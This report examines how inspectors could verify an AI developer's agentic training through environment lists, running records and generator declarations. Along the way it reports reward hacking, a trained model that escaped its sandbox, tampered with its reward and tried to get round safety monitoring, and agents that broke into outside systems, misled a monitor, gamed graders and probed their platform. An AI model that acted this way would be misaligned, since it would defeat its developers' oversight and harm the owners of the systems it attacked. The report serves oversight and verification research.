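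Some of the fixed parts are more informative than others. The reward formula is the easiest to write down, but changing it made little difference to the scores in experiments by Chae and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, although the tasks may have differed more than the scores did. The prompts matter more, since a vague one led to one-line bugs and a specific one to large deletions. Bonuses can be informative too. Explorer-Zero gives its proposer extra reward for each subtask and each additional app it uses, so an inspector who read the formula would know that the training favoured long tasks across many apps.

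The starting material is probably the main limit on the tasks a model can propose. A proposer that receives only calendar programs can't plant bugs in a web browser. An inspector can also count and open the Docker images before the run. But the model can improve at tasks it didn't practise. The SWE-growth model trained on repairing code in ordinary software projects, and its score on terminal jobs rose from 11.0% to 17.2%.

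## Whether a static list can show what a model was trained on

When a model invents its own tasks, a list filed before training can describe only the machinery that will produce them. A sceptic could conclude that a **static list**, an inventory that stays fixed once training starts, is useless. The argument would go like this:

1. A list of environments reassures an inspector only if it is complete.
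2. A developer who uses generators can't list every environment before training.
3. An environment missing from the list can differ from the listed ones in the respect that the rule regulates, for instance by rewarding long sequences of actions.
4. A few such environments can change what the finished model does.

Therefore a static list can't reassure an inspector about a model's training.

No one seems to have published this argument about environment lists, so the argument and most of the objections to it are this report's own. The closest published argument concerns documentation. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that describing a dataset works best when the dataset doesn't change. It calls past methods of documenting data "insufficient" for systems that learn from feedback, because those systems produce new data through their own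 decisions. It proposes a document that developers keep updating, recording what the system optimises for and how that has changed. A companion policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), calls for outside authorities to use these documents to monitor systems in safety-critical fields.

Gilbert and colleagues worry mainly about systems that keep changing after release, and they write for developers willing to examine their own choices. An inspector also has to consider that a developer may be hiding something.

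### Does the list have to be complete?

A developer who trains a model in a forbidden environment will leave it off the list, and so will file the same clean list as an honest developer. An inspector who thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is cheating should therefore still think so after seeing a clean list.

Honest developers can also miss things. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company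 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A collection of transcripts isn't an inventory of environments, but the case shows how a company can unintentionally leave out the item that matters most.

Even so, the first premise is too strong. An inspector who is looking for agents only needs the list to include everything agentic, so most omissions wouldn't matter. Barber and Denain note that most maths problems don't need an environment, because the model uses no tools. One honest developer might therefore list its maths problems while another left them off, and neither list would mislead anyone about agents.

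The list also doesn't have to prove by itself that nothing agentic is missing. Baker and colleagues divide verifying AI agreements into two jobs, checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An environment list could help with the first job while other evidence covers the second. Testimony from whistleblowers and staff interviews probably carries over most easily from chips to software, since it doesn't depend on measuring hardware. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are.

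If a language model writes an environment for less than a dollar, one engineer with a script might be able to add it to a training run secretly. A hand-built environment is harder to hide because its builders know about it, as do the engineers who add it to the run and study the rollouts. An incomplete list can still reassure an inspector, but only alongside evidence that no agentic environments are missing, and that evidence is weakest for the cheapest environments.

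### Completeness at the price of vagueness

Whether a developer can list everything in advance depends on whether the list is of tasks or interfaces. Nobody could have listed the Absolute Zero Reasoner's tasks before its training run. But the model answered all of them through the same interface, a single written reply, so a list of interfaces with that one entry would have been complete throughout the run.

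This is a good objection to the second premise if the rule bans agentic environments outright. When every declared interface allows one reply and no tools, a generator can't produce an agentic task within it, so the inspector doesn't need to see the tasks. But the entry has to state what happens to the reply. A reply could contain a 200-line script, and a grader could run the script on a simulated server and reward the result. The model would then have done a long job in what looks like one step. An entry that says the grader compares the reply with a stored answer would rule this out.

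The objection is much weaker if the rule allows narrow agents, because a complete list of interfaces can still be too vague to show how broad the training was. The entry "computer terminal", for example, would cover training on server repairs as well as training on break-ins.

The most detailed list that a developer could complete in advance depends on how the tasks arise:

| Source of the tasks | Most detailed complete list before training | What the inspector still can't tell |
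|---|---|---|
| Procedural generator with fixed settings | Program, settings, seeds and interface | Nothing about the tasks, given time to run the program |
| Environments that the developer stores before training | The environments themselves | Nothing in principle, though reading them could take years |
| Curriculum that selects from a fixed generator | Program, range of settings and selection rule | How often the model practised each kind of task |
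| Language model that writes environments during training | The model, its prompts and the tests for its code | What the environments reward |
| Task proposer that changes during training | Interface, reward formula and starting material | What the tasks were |

The second premise is therefore true of tasks that depend on the model's progress and of environments that a model writes during the run. It is false of interfaces if the generator can't change them. A developer could also make the premise false by generating everything up front, but the self-play experiments suggest that this might reduce performance somewhat.

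### Environments that share an interface

The third premise fails if all the environments a generator can produce are alike in the respect being regulated. Suppose the software that runs the environments allows three tools and ends each attempt after five actions. An environment generated halfway through training can't give the model a fourth tool or a sixth action, so the inspector doesn't need to have seen it.

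However, when researchers say that all their environments have the same interface, they often don't mean that the tools are the same. All of TRACE's environments share four functions, but one of them returns the list of permitted actions, and that list can contain anything, so the shared interface doesn't show what a model can do in each environment. An inspector would need to know whether the tools themselves are fixed, or only the format in which each environment presents them.

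A fixed set of tools doesn't determine what a model is trained to do. In Self-play SWE-RL, the model used the same editor and command line to repair software and to sabotage it. This doesn't matter for a rule that regulates only the number of actions, but if a rule also regulates what training rewards, for example by banning environments that reward breaking into computers, knowing the interface isn't enough to check compliance.

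Conversely, changing the interface can alter the effect of training even when the tasks stay the same. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding tool descriptions to some of Anthropic's chat environments, without changing the users' requests, led to a small but significant reduction in what it calls agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

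An inventory that described these environments by their requests would have had the same entries before and after the change. In this case the tools also made the model slightly better behaved, so an inspector who treated every mention of tools as a warning sign would have discouraged a useful kind of training.

The premise holds for most generators that researchers have described, because these were designed to produce variety. A developer could deliberately restrict a generator, but the inspector would then have to check the restriction as well as the list.

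### What "coding problems" can mean

A reader can also overlook an agentic environment that is on the list. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and ByteDance, converts ordinary coding problems into multi-step tool-use training.

One example in CodeGym is finding the number closest to a target in a sorted list. In an ordinary coding exercise, a model writes a function in one reply and a grader tests it. In CodeGym, another language model turns the pieces of a working solution into tools. The model in training can't see the list. One tool returns the list's length and the target, another returns the number at a chosen position, and a third submits the answer.

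Suppose the hidden list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8. The model checks the middle number, 9, then the two smaller numbers, 2 and 5, and submits 9. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

The conversion sometimes produces an environment that no model could solve with the tools provided. To catch these, a language model writes ten programs that attempt the problem using only the tools, and CodeGym keeps the environment if at least one program passes every test. Du and colleagues then kept only tasks that

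- take between 10 and 256 tool calls to solve
- offer at least four different tools
- defeat a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights in at least three out of four attempts.

CodeGym has about 13,000 environments and over 80,000 tasks, which take an average of 44 steps to solve. They are clearly agentic under the working definition. A developer who used the original coding problems and another who used CodeGym could both truthfully write "coding problems, graded automatically" in their inventories.

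The table gives the scores of three sizes of Qwen2.5 before and after this training, as percentages. None of the tests involves writing code.

| Test | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights | 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 12.8 → 17.3 | 26.8 → 31.2 | 25.2 → 31.2 |
| τ-bench, shop customer service | 4.5 → 7.6 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 49.2 → 57.0 |
| τ²-bench, customer service | 14.9 → 15.5 | 24.7 → 30.7 | 22.6 → 25.8 |
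| ALFWorld, household tasks in a text game | 43.6 → 51.3 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 80.4 → 82.8 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 11.3 → 12.6 | 24.2 → 29.0 | 27.6 → 31.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 57.9 → 57.6 | 70.0 → 71.2 | 72.2 → 73.3 |

The gains in customer service and household tasks matter most here because they suggest that a model can learn general agentic skills from material that began as programming exercises. Some of the differences may be noise, since the household test used only 50 problems and each larger model had only one training run.

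CodeGym's main comparisons also don't isolate the effect of turning the problems into tool use, since they compare its training method with others on the same environments. For the 32-billion-weight model, the average score across the tests rose from 42.3 to 49.6 with reinforcement learning. Training on 10,000 successful attempts by a stronger model instead raised it to 47.9, about three-quarters of the gain. As with Reasoning Core, an inventory limited to reinforcement learning could omit CodeGym if a model was trained only on such attempts.

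The label also can't show how a model approached the tasks during training. Once they had all the information, models that write out long chains of reasoning sometimes solved CodeGym tasks by reasoning instead of using the tools. To prevent this, Du and colleagues made the tasks harder to solve by reasoning alone. The same environment can therefore give one model plenty of practice with tools and another very little.

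Labels also change meaning over time. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments had moved from simple tests towards covering a programmer's whole working day, with GitHub, an issue tracker and a code editor. An inspector who approved the entry "coding" one year could be approving something quite different under the same name two years later.

As with procedural generators, an entry that gives the interface and its limits as well as the subject would solve much of this problem. An inspector could then tell "coding problems, one reply, no tools" from "coding problems, 4 to 15 tools, up to 256 calls" at a glance.

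### Eighty environments open to cheating

The last premise is that a few environments can change the finished model. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on **reward hacking**, which is when a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026 after the cybersecurity incidents, briefly describes the experiment.

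Anthropic selected 80 of its real reinforcement-learning environments that were open to cheating. In some, the company's monitoring had detected a model cheating during at least one real training run. In others, a quality review had found the weakness. Anthropic then trained an Opus-class model on all 80 (Opus is its line of large models).

The company tested the resulting model in simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Another language model made up the response to every tool call, so the model being tested never touched a real system. The tested model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in, and to attack simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice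 on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. In another test, it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity scenarios on the original model, as it was before training on the 80 environments, and on several of the company's public models. None misbehaved as much as the trained model. The comparison with the original model shows that the extra training made the difference, but not that cheating was the cause, since Anthropic mentions no model that received the same amount of training in 80 sound environments.

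Other work supports Anthropic's explanation. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). In that study, models that discovered cheats while practising coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom also ran their own version of the study outside a company's production training.

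Anthropic already had all 80 environments and could have listed every one. Even a complete inventory probably wouldn't have revealed the flaws in their graders, because an entry wouldn't normally mention a flaw the developer hadn't noticed. Monitoring rollouts and reviewing the graders exposed the flaws.

The experiment also doesn't show what a small share of such environments would do in a normal training mix. Anthropic chose these 80 because they were open to cheating. In a normal run, many more sound environments would reward honest work, which might outweigh the effect of the exploitable ones. Some indirect evidence supports this. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for faults, yet none of its public models behaved as badly as the experimental one. This evidence is weak, because the faults included broken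 tasks and misconfigurations as well as cheatable graders, and Anthropic doesn't say which public models it tested. It also suspects that flaws it missed contributed to the real incidents.

A real training run provides a milder example than breaking into computers. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun during training to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments had mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the model also wrote the notes in tasks that didn't. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint, which undid three days of training, and changed the environments. The habit had spread from one part of the training mix to the rest, although Anthropic gives no figure for how large that part was.

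Cheating may also be easier to learn than working through long tasks. A model that already uses tools well might need only a few successes to discover that cheating earns reward, while one that can't yet complete a 40-step job probably needs a lot of practice to learn how. Most of the CodeGym models trained for about 100 updates, each with 512 tasks and eight attempts per task, or roughly 400,000 rollouts in total. In the Agent World Model experiments, training on only ten environments made the smallest model worse.

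The evidence therefore supports the fourth premise better for changes in conduct than for gains in ability. Ten missing environments might do little harm if a tool-only rule is meant to stop models from becoming capable of long independent work. If the rule is meant to stop models from pursuing a high score by any available means, even a few missing environments could be serious, though no published experiment shows how few would be enough.

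### What a static list is still good for

With those qualifications, the sceptic is right that a static list can't by itself show what a model trained on, at least when generators run during training. But there could still be good reasons for an agreement to require one.

A company that leaves a secret violation off its list also makes a false statement, which can be easier to prove than the violation itself. A single rollout from an undeclared environment, or an email about building it, can be enough to show that the list was false, whereas without a list an accuser has to reconstruct the company's training from scratch to show that it trained an agent.

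An inspector can infer more from a clean list when false lists are more likely to be exposed. Suppose the inspector initially sees a 20% chance that a list is false, and whistleblowers, interviews or leaks would expose a quarter of all false lists within a year. If nothing comes out in that year, the inspector's estimate should fall to about 16%. If they would expose three-quarters of false lists, it should fall to about 6%. These exposure rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out developers who decide not to cheat because they expect someone to talk.

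Former employees can contradict a list only if its entries are specific enough to be false. They could hardly contradict "coding problems", but could easily contradict "coding problems, one reply, no tools". If an agreement required each entry to state its interface and step limit, the list would be easier to read and to disprove.

A developer could refuse to file a list, or file one without the required details. A missing list is much easier to notice than an environment left off a list. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and that inspectors can presume that a party who refuses has broken the underlying rule, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

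A list can also make particular people responsible. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. If a named person had to sign for each entry, an inspector would know whom to ask about a dismissed warning. This works less well for a generator that runs during training, since nobody can reasonably vouch for environments that don't exist yet.

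A static list suits environments that people build by hand, because these usually exist well before training starts. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make sure that models can't cheat an environment's grader, so a developer has time to list the environment.

Other companies also know about many of these environments. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, so developers have a reason to buy environments that their competitors can also buy. The same environment could appear in several inventories. If one developer listed a copy of an office chat program as "reading comprehension" and another listed it as "multi-step office work", an inspector would know which entry to examine first. Software companies are another source of evidence. OpenAI has partnerships with the commerce companies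 Shopify and Stripe, and Anthropic has one with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think it likely that such partners often help create the environments or tasks.

Demand for carefully built environments comes partly from the poor quality of the alternatives. In early 2026, a researcher at one AI lab complained to Barber and Denain that people use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. As generated copies improve, a static list of environments will cover a smaller part of training.

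## Recording environments as they are used

A developer can't list in advance the environments that a generator will write next month, but it can keep a copy of each one as it appears. A **running record** is a log, made during training, of the environments and tasks that a model used. Because the log covers only training that has already happened, the developer doesn't have to predict anything, as it would for an inventory. An inventory is a promise about future training, and a developer can break it by accident if a generator produces something unexpected.

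Nobody seems to have published a design for using such a record to check agent training, so the details must be inferred. There is better evidence on whether a developer could keep one. AI companies already store training transcripts, and some have published what they found and missed when they searched them.

### Storing each environment before the model trains on it

A log of environment names would be as vague as an inventory entry that read "coding problems". For the record to be useful, the developer has to store every generated environment in full before the model trains on it, because recreating it later may not be possible. If the model in Self-play SWE-RL plants a bug by deleting a calendar program's code for repeating events, a second attempt would probably delete something else, and the next update changes the model itself.

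A developer could build the rule into its training software:

1. The generator writes an environment.
2. A separate program copies the files to storage that neither the generator nor the model in training can alter. It calculates an identifier from the files, so that any change to them gives a different identifier.
3. The training software fetches the environment from storage, and has no other way to get one.
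4. After each rollout, the software adds the transcript, everything the grader received, and the score.
5. When the software updates the weights, it notes which rollouts it used.

Under step 3, a failed copy stops the rollout. If the software could also take environments straight from the generator, a failed copy would leave an unnoticed gap in the record. Step 5 matters for methods like the later version of level replay, in which the agent acts in many levels that it never learns from.

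The entry for the calendar bug might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The number calculated from the stored files |
| Origin | The model in training, after update 212, and the prompt it received |
| Starting state | The calendar project's Docker image and the list of deleted lines |
| Task | The instruction to make the failing tests pass |
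| Interface | Bash and an editor, with at most 150 actions |
| Grader | The tests, the script that runs them, and the files they checked |
| Use | Eight repair attempts, two of them successful, all used in update 213 |
| Earlier versions | None |

Planting the bug needs an entry of its own, since the model also earned reward for that.

With such entries, an inspector would only need to count tool calls to tell apart the two developers who declared the same version of RandomWorld but trained on tasks of very different lengths. The inspector would also not need to reconstruct which tasks an automatic curriculum had picked.

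An environment that includes the live internet is hard to store, because the developer can save the pages a model visited but not the others it might have visited. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's reason is security, but the restriction would also make environments easier to store.

An environment can also include other models as judges, opponents or simulated users. The developer needs to store a frozen model only once, but if a judge trains alongside the solver, the developer needs to save a new copy every time the judge's weights change.

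### Anthropic's environments

Anthropic has given the most detailed account of a developer losing track of its environments. It noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat, and after that model it began building tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning. These tools grew from a few classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs.

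By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to judge each environment the system flagged, and cheatable and misconfigured environments were arriving faster than staff could remove or fix them.

Anthropic also found that some runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic tries to keep graders from seeing this reasoning, because a model rewarded or penalized for it may learn to hide its actual reasoning. The company traced the accident to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments.

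Anthropic rebuilt that software during its month-long freeze in April, when it flagged over 10% of its environments. Environments and rewards must now follow an agreed specification. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it during the freeze, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another run. Anthropic says it is also tightening the rules for dismissing a monitor's warning, which reviewers had sometimes done wrongly.

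This is Anthropic's own account, and the company was looking for faults rather than trying to produce a list. It evidently knew which environments it had, since it could freeze them all, ask their owners to repair them, and work out what share were faulty. But it didn't reliably know what some of them rewarded. A running record built only from Anthropic's descriptions of its environments could therefore have included every environment and still been wrong about many of them. Anthropic also had a strong reason to get this right, since its experiment with 80 cheatable environments suggests that such faults can make its models dangerous.

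Freezing and re-certifying environments would be harder when a generator writes new ones during training. The ClawEnvKit pipeline could write about 1,400 environments a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 15 people working full-time, and freezing them would mean switching the generator off.

### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks Anthropic should have caught the chain-of-thought accident much earlier. According to its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, graders saw the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different error had already exposed the reasoning to graders in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training, and Redwood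 argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then.

Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that a random 100 would include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. Redwood estimates that one person could have noticed the error in a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch such faults before training would have taken a couple of weeks. It admits to guessing about how Anthropic works internally.

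The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so 100 random examples would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. Redwood proposes an automatic test that could cover far more cases. A program would alter the reasoning in a transcript, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the score changed.

For this kind of check, a running record has to contain what the grader actually received. Anthropic's staff presumably believed that graders could not see the reasoning, so a record based on the environment's intended settings would have contained the same mistake.

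Redwood also partly defends Anthropic. It thanks the company for reporting the errors and notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend much on reading the model's reasoning, so the errors may not be typical of work Anthropic considers more important. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI turned out to have made a similar mistake, though both leading developers had good reasons to keep reasoning away from graders. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses the OpenAI staff's own account of that mistake.

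### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for unauthorised access to outside systems tests whether a company can find what it is looking for in its own transcripts. The first search covered only tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it missed one of the four incidents. In the missed incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent for the first search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

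The second search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including some from reinforcement-learning environments, and didn't depend on anyone's belief about which ones had internet access. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

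An inspector could look for agentic training in a similar way. The first stage could be a program that flags every rollout with more than, say, ten tool calls. CodeGym's tasks take an average of 44 steps, so the program would flag their rollouts even if the developer had labelled the environments "coding problems". The inspector would have to choose the threshold carefully, since a model that uses Python to check its arithmetic also makes tool calls.

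The second stage is less dependable. In a separate test, Anthropic checked whether its newest monitors would have caught three of the incidents. The monitors that read transcripts after the fact missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor. An inspector could reduce this risk by having the reviewing model judge the actions without reading the reasoning. Human review would be impractical, since reading 9.2 million transcripts at a minute each would take about 77 working years.

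Outsiders haven't yet confirmed the result. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### Audits during the Avalon-M1 run

Anthropic searched for rare events after they had happened. General Reasoning, a smaller company, looked for faults continually while it trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion weights. The model learned to work as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others. It was trained in 147 environments (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026, *Avalon-M1*). The company checked the environments before the run, then audited the rollouts every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round.

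Each audit had four kinds of check:

- They looked for events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results.
- They counted the sessions that ended because the software had failed.
- They searched the tool calls and outputs for suspicious patterns, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from a site that might hold the answer.
- They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and examined the three best sessions in each environment by rebuilding the finished work from the record of edits.

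The last check caught a trick in an environment where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, because many test cases expected an error. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score. In another environment, agents had to build a database server in the programming language Rust. One agent submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python.

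Over the run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories (folders of code with a history of changes). In 60 environments, the model could see some form of the right answer, for example in the feedback on a failed attempt. The team first found many kinds of fault in the rollouts, not by reading the code. A record of the environments without the rollouts would have hidden much of what these environments rewarded.

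Agents sometimes found another way to cheat after a fault was fixed. In a set of software bugs called OpenSWE, agents could find the solution in the project's saved history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, agents in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

An inventory filed at the start could have listed all 147 environments and stayed complete, but many of its descriptions would have been out of date by the end. The mix of environments also changed, because the researchers used automatic curricula to choose environments, tasks and the time allowed for each. A running record would need a new entry for every repaired version, linked to the old one, and the dates when the model used each version.

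Zarov and colleagues report on their own work, which covers a manageable 147 environments. Examining the three best sessions in each means reading at most 441 sessions per round. With 100,000 generated environments, it would mean reading up to 300,000. The automatic checks would scale much better, but they can find a suspicious pattern only if someone has thought to look for it.

### What storage and review would cost

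Storing environments is cheap compared with training. An environment from Agent World Model has about 2,000 lines of code and takes up perhaps 200 kilobytes with its database and tasks, so a million of them would fill 200 gigabytes. Cloud companies charge roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so storing them all would cost about $4 a month. Docker images are much larger, often a gigabyte or more, but thousands of tasks can share one stored image.

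Transcripts take more space. If they average 100 kilobytes each, 481 million of them fill about 48 terabytes and cost around $1,000 a month to store. Long agent sessions could be a hundred times larger, which would raise the cost to about $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 is more than 10,000 times that.

Reviewing environments costs more than recording them. In Agent World Model, writing each environment with GPT-5 cost about 57 cents. Having a language model read an environment once should cost less than writing it, so a single automated reading of a million environments should cost at most $570,000. Reviewing the rollouts is more expensive, because a model may attempt the same task hundreds of times.

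OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the best published figure for the computing needed to review rollouts. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models use to produce their output, though this varies widely by type of work. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model, but doesn't say what share of its total computing that covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't charge customers for it.

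Mechanize estimates that each reinforcement-learning task uses $2,400 of computing. If all of that went on inference, monitoring would add $480 per task. This is more than the price of some tasks written by people, and thousands of times the cost of generating a task with Agent World Model, about 6 cents.

OpenAI's classifiers examine every piece of text the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which look for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. An inspector might not need anything so thorough. A program that counts tool calls and lists the tools in each rollout would cost almost nothing, but it would show only how long the tasks were, not what they rewarded.

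### Finding a violation after the model has learned from it

By the time an inspector reads an entry, the model may already have trained on the environment. The developer can sometimes undo this by going back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training. But the longer the inspector takes, the more training the developer has to discard. If inspections were monthly, a violation early in the month could mean losing several weeks of training, and the developer would have a strong reason to argue that the environment was harmless.

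After going back, the developer still has the weights of the model that trained on the forbidden environment, unless it deletes them. The developer has also learned which environments work.

An agreement could instead require each environment to wait in storage until someone approves it. The running record would then become an inventory that grows during training. This might work for environments generated in large batches, as in EnvHarness, but not for self-play. A full run of the Absolute Zero Reasoner had 500 rounds, each with new tasks, so waiting a day for approval in each round would add 500 days.

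Automatic approval would be fast enough. The storage program could take only seconds to reject an environment that offers a forbidden tool or allows too many actions. A rule about what graders reward would be harder for it to enforce, especially when the grader is a language model.

OpenAI's recent guidelines suggest another point at which someone could consult the record. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says that a second member of staff writes a report looking for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders then review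 it, and any one of them can stop the run.

The guidelines are about misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI has no plan to restrict itself to tools. Still, when a run has to pause for review, the pause is a natural time for an inspector to read the record, before the developer invests more in the model.

### Who writes the record

The developer's own software would write the record, so a developer who wanted to hide an environment could run it on software that doesn't log anything. The inspector would then have the same problem as with the eleventh environment missing from an inventory. But a running record gives the inspector more to compare, since the recorded rollouts should account for every weight update and for the computing the run used.

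The same OpenAI guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Like a tamper-evident log, this protects entries from later editing, but neither can prevent someone from writing a false entry or leaving one out.

The model in training could also interfere with the record. Avalon-M1-Mini's agents had almost complete control of the simulated computers they worked on, and could have replaced the tools used to check their work. Zarov and colleagues therefore kept a log of every tool call outside those computers. They saw agents probing the underlying platform in 25 environments, for example by trying to shut down the program that carried out their commands. These attempts only ended the agents' own sessions.

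Protection against the model doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the company. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Some companies have started giving selected outsiders access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will receive relevant training data and records of interventions in training, and will test whether training encouraged the models to work against their developers. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the published report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

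Assessors with this kind of access could compare a running record with the source code and what engineers tell them, which is probably the best chance of finding an environment the company left out. They would still depend on the company to show them the right systems.

Even a company with full access to its own records may not be able to explain what its model learned. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched its training data back to the Claude 4 models for the source of Mythos 5's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. The company found examples of this reasoning in its reinforcement-learning transcripts, but the examples didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic couldn't identify a definite cause.

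## Declaring the generator instead of its environments

With a running record, an inspector learns about an environment only once it exists, and often only after the model has trained on it. A developer could inform the inspector sooner by declaring the generator, which is the program or model that will produce the environments. The inspector could then examine one generator instead of a million environments.

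Nobody seems to have published a format for such a declaration, so the contents below are inferred from how the generators described above work.

### What the declaration would contain

Each part is there because a developer could otherwise change it without filing anything false.

| Part of the declaration | What a developer could do if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Code, including its version | Add a rare kind of task that appears only at unusual settings |
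| Parameter ranges | Raise a limit of one tool call to 50 |
| Prompts | Ask a language model for break-ins instead of bookings |
| Identity and weights of any model used | Swap in a model that writes longer or riskier tasks |
| Validators and filters | Keep only the tasks that need many steps |
| Curriculum rule | Spend most of the training on the hardest tasks |
| Interface | Add a tool, such as Python, to old tasks |
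| Seeds | Look through the output and keep the tasks it prefers |
| Number of tasks drawn | Train on ten million tasks instead of 1,000 |

The choice of seeds can change what a generator teaches. If one maze in 1,000 teaches a skill that the developer wants to hide, the developer can try a billion seeds and keep the million or so that produce such mazes. The program is still the one the developer declared, but the whole run consists of tasks that it rarely makes. The developer can't do this if it has to commit in advance to "seeds 1 to 1,000,000" in the declaration.

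The model's weights may be the hardest part to get. RandomWorld and Agent World Model used paid access to GPT-4o and GPT-5, whose weights only OpenAI has. A company can also update a model without changing its name, so the name alone doesn't identify which version wrote the environments. An agreement would need the model supplier's cooperation, or would have to restrict developers to generators whose weights they hold.

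European law already requires a limited version of such a declaration. Under the AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. One section covers synthetic data, meaning data created to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The company must name any generating model that is on the market, link to that model's summary, and describe any other model it used, including its own unreleased ones.

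The form has no field for prompts, filters or the amount of synthetic data. Companies give only the total size of each type of training data, in broad ranges (the middle one for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens), and they may leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate. They don't have to publish the summary until the model goes on sale, long after training has begun.

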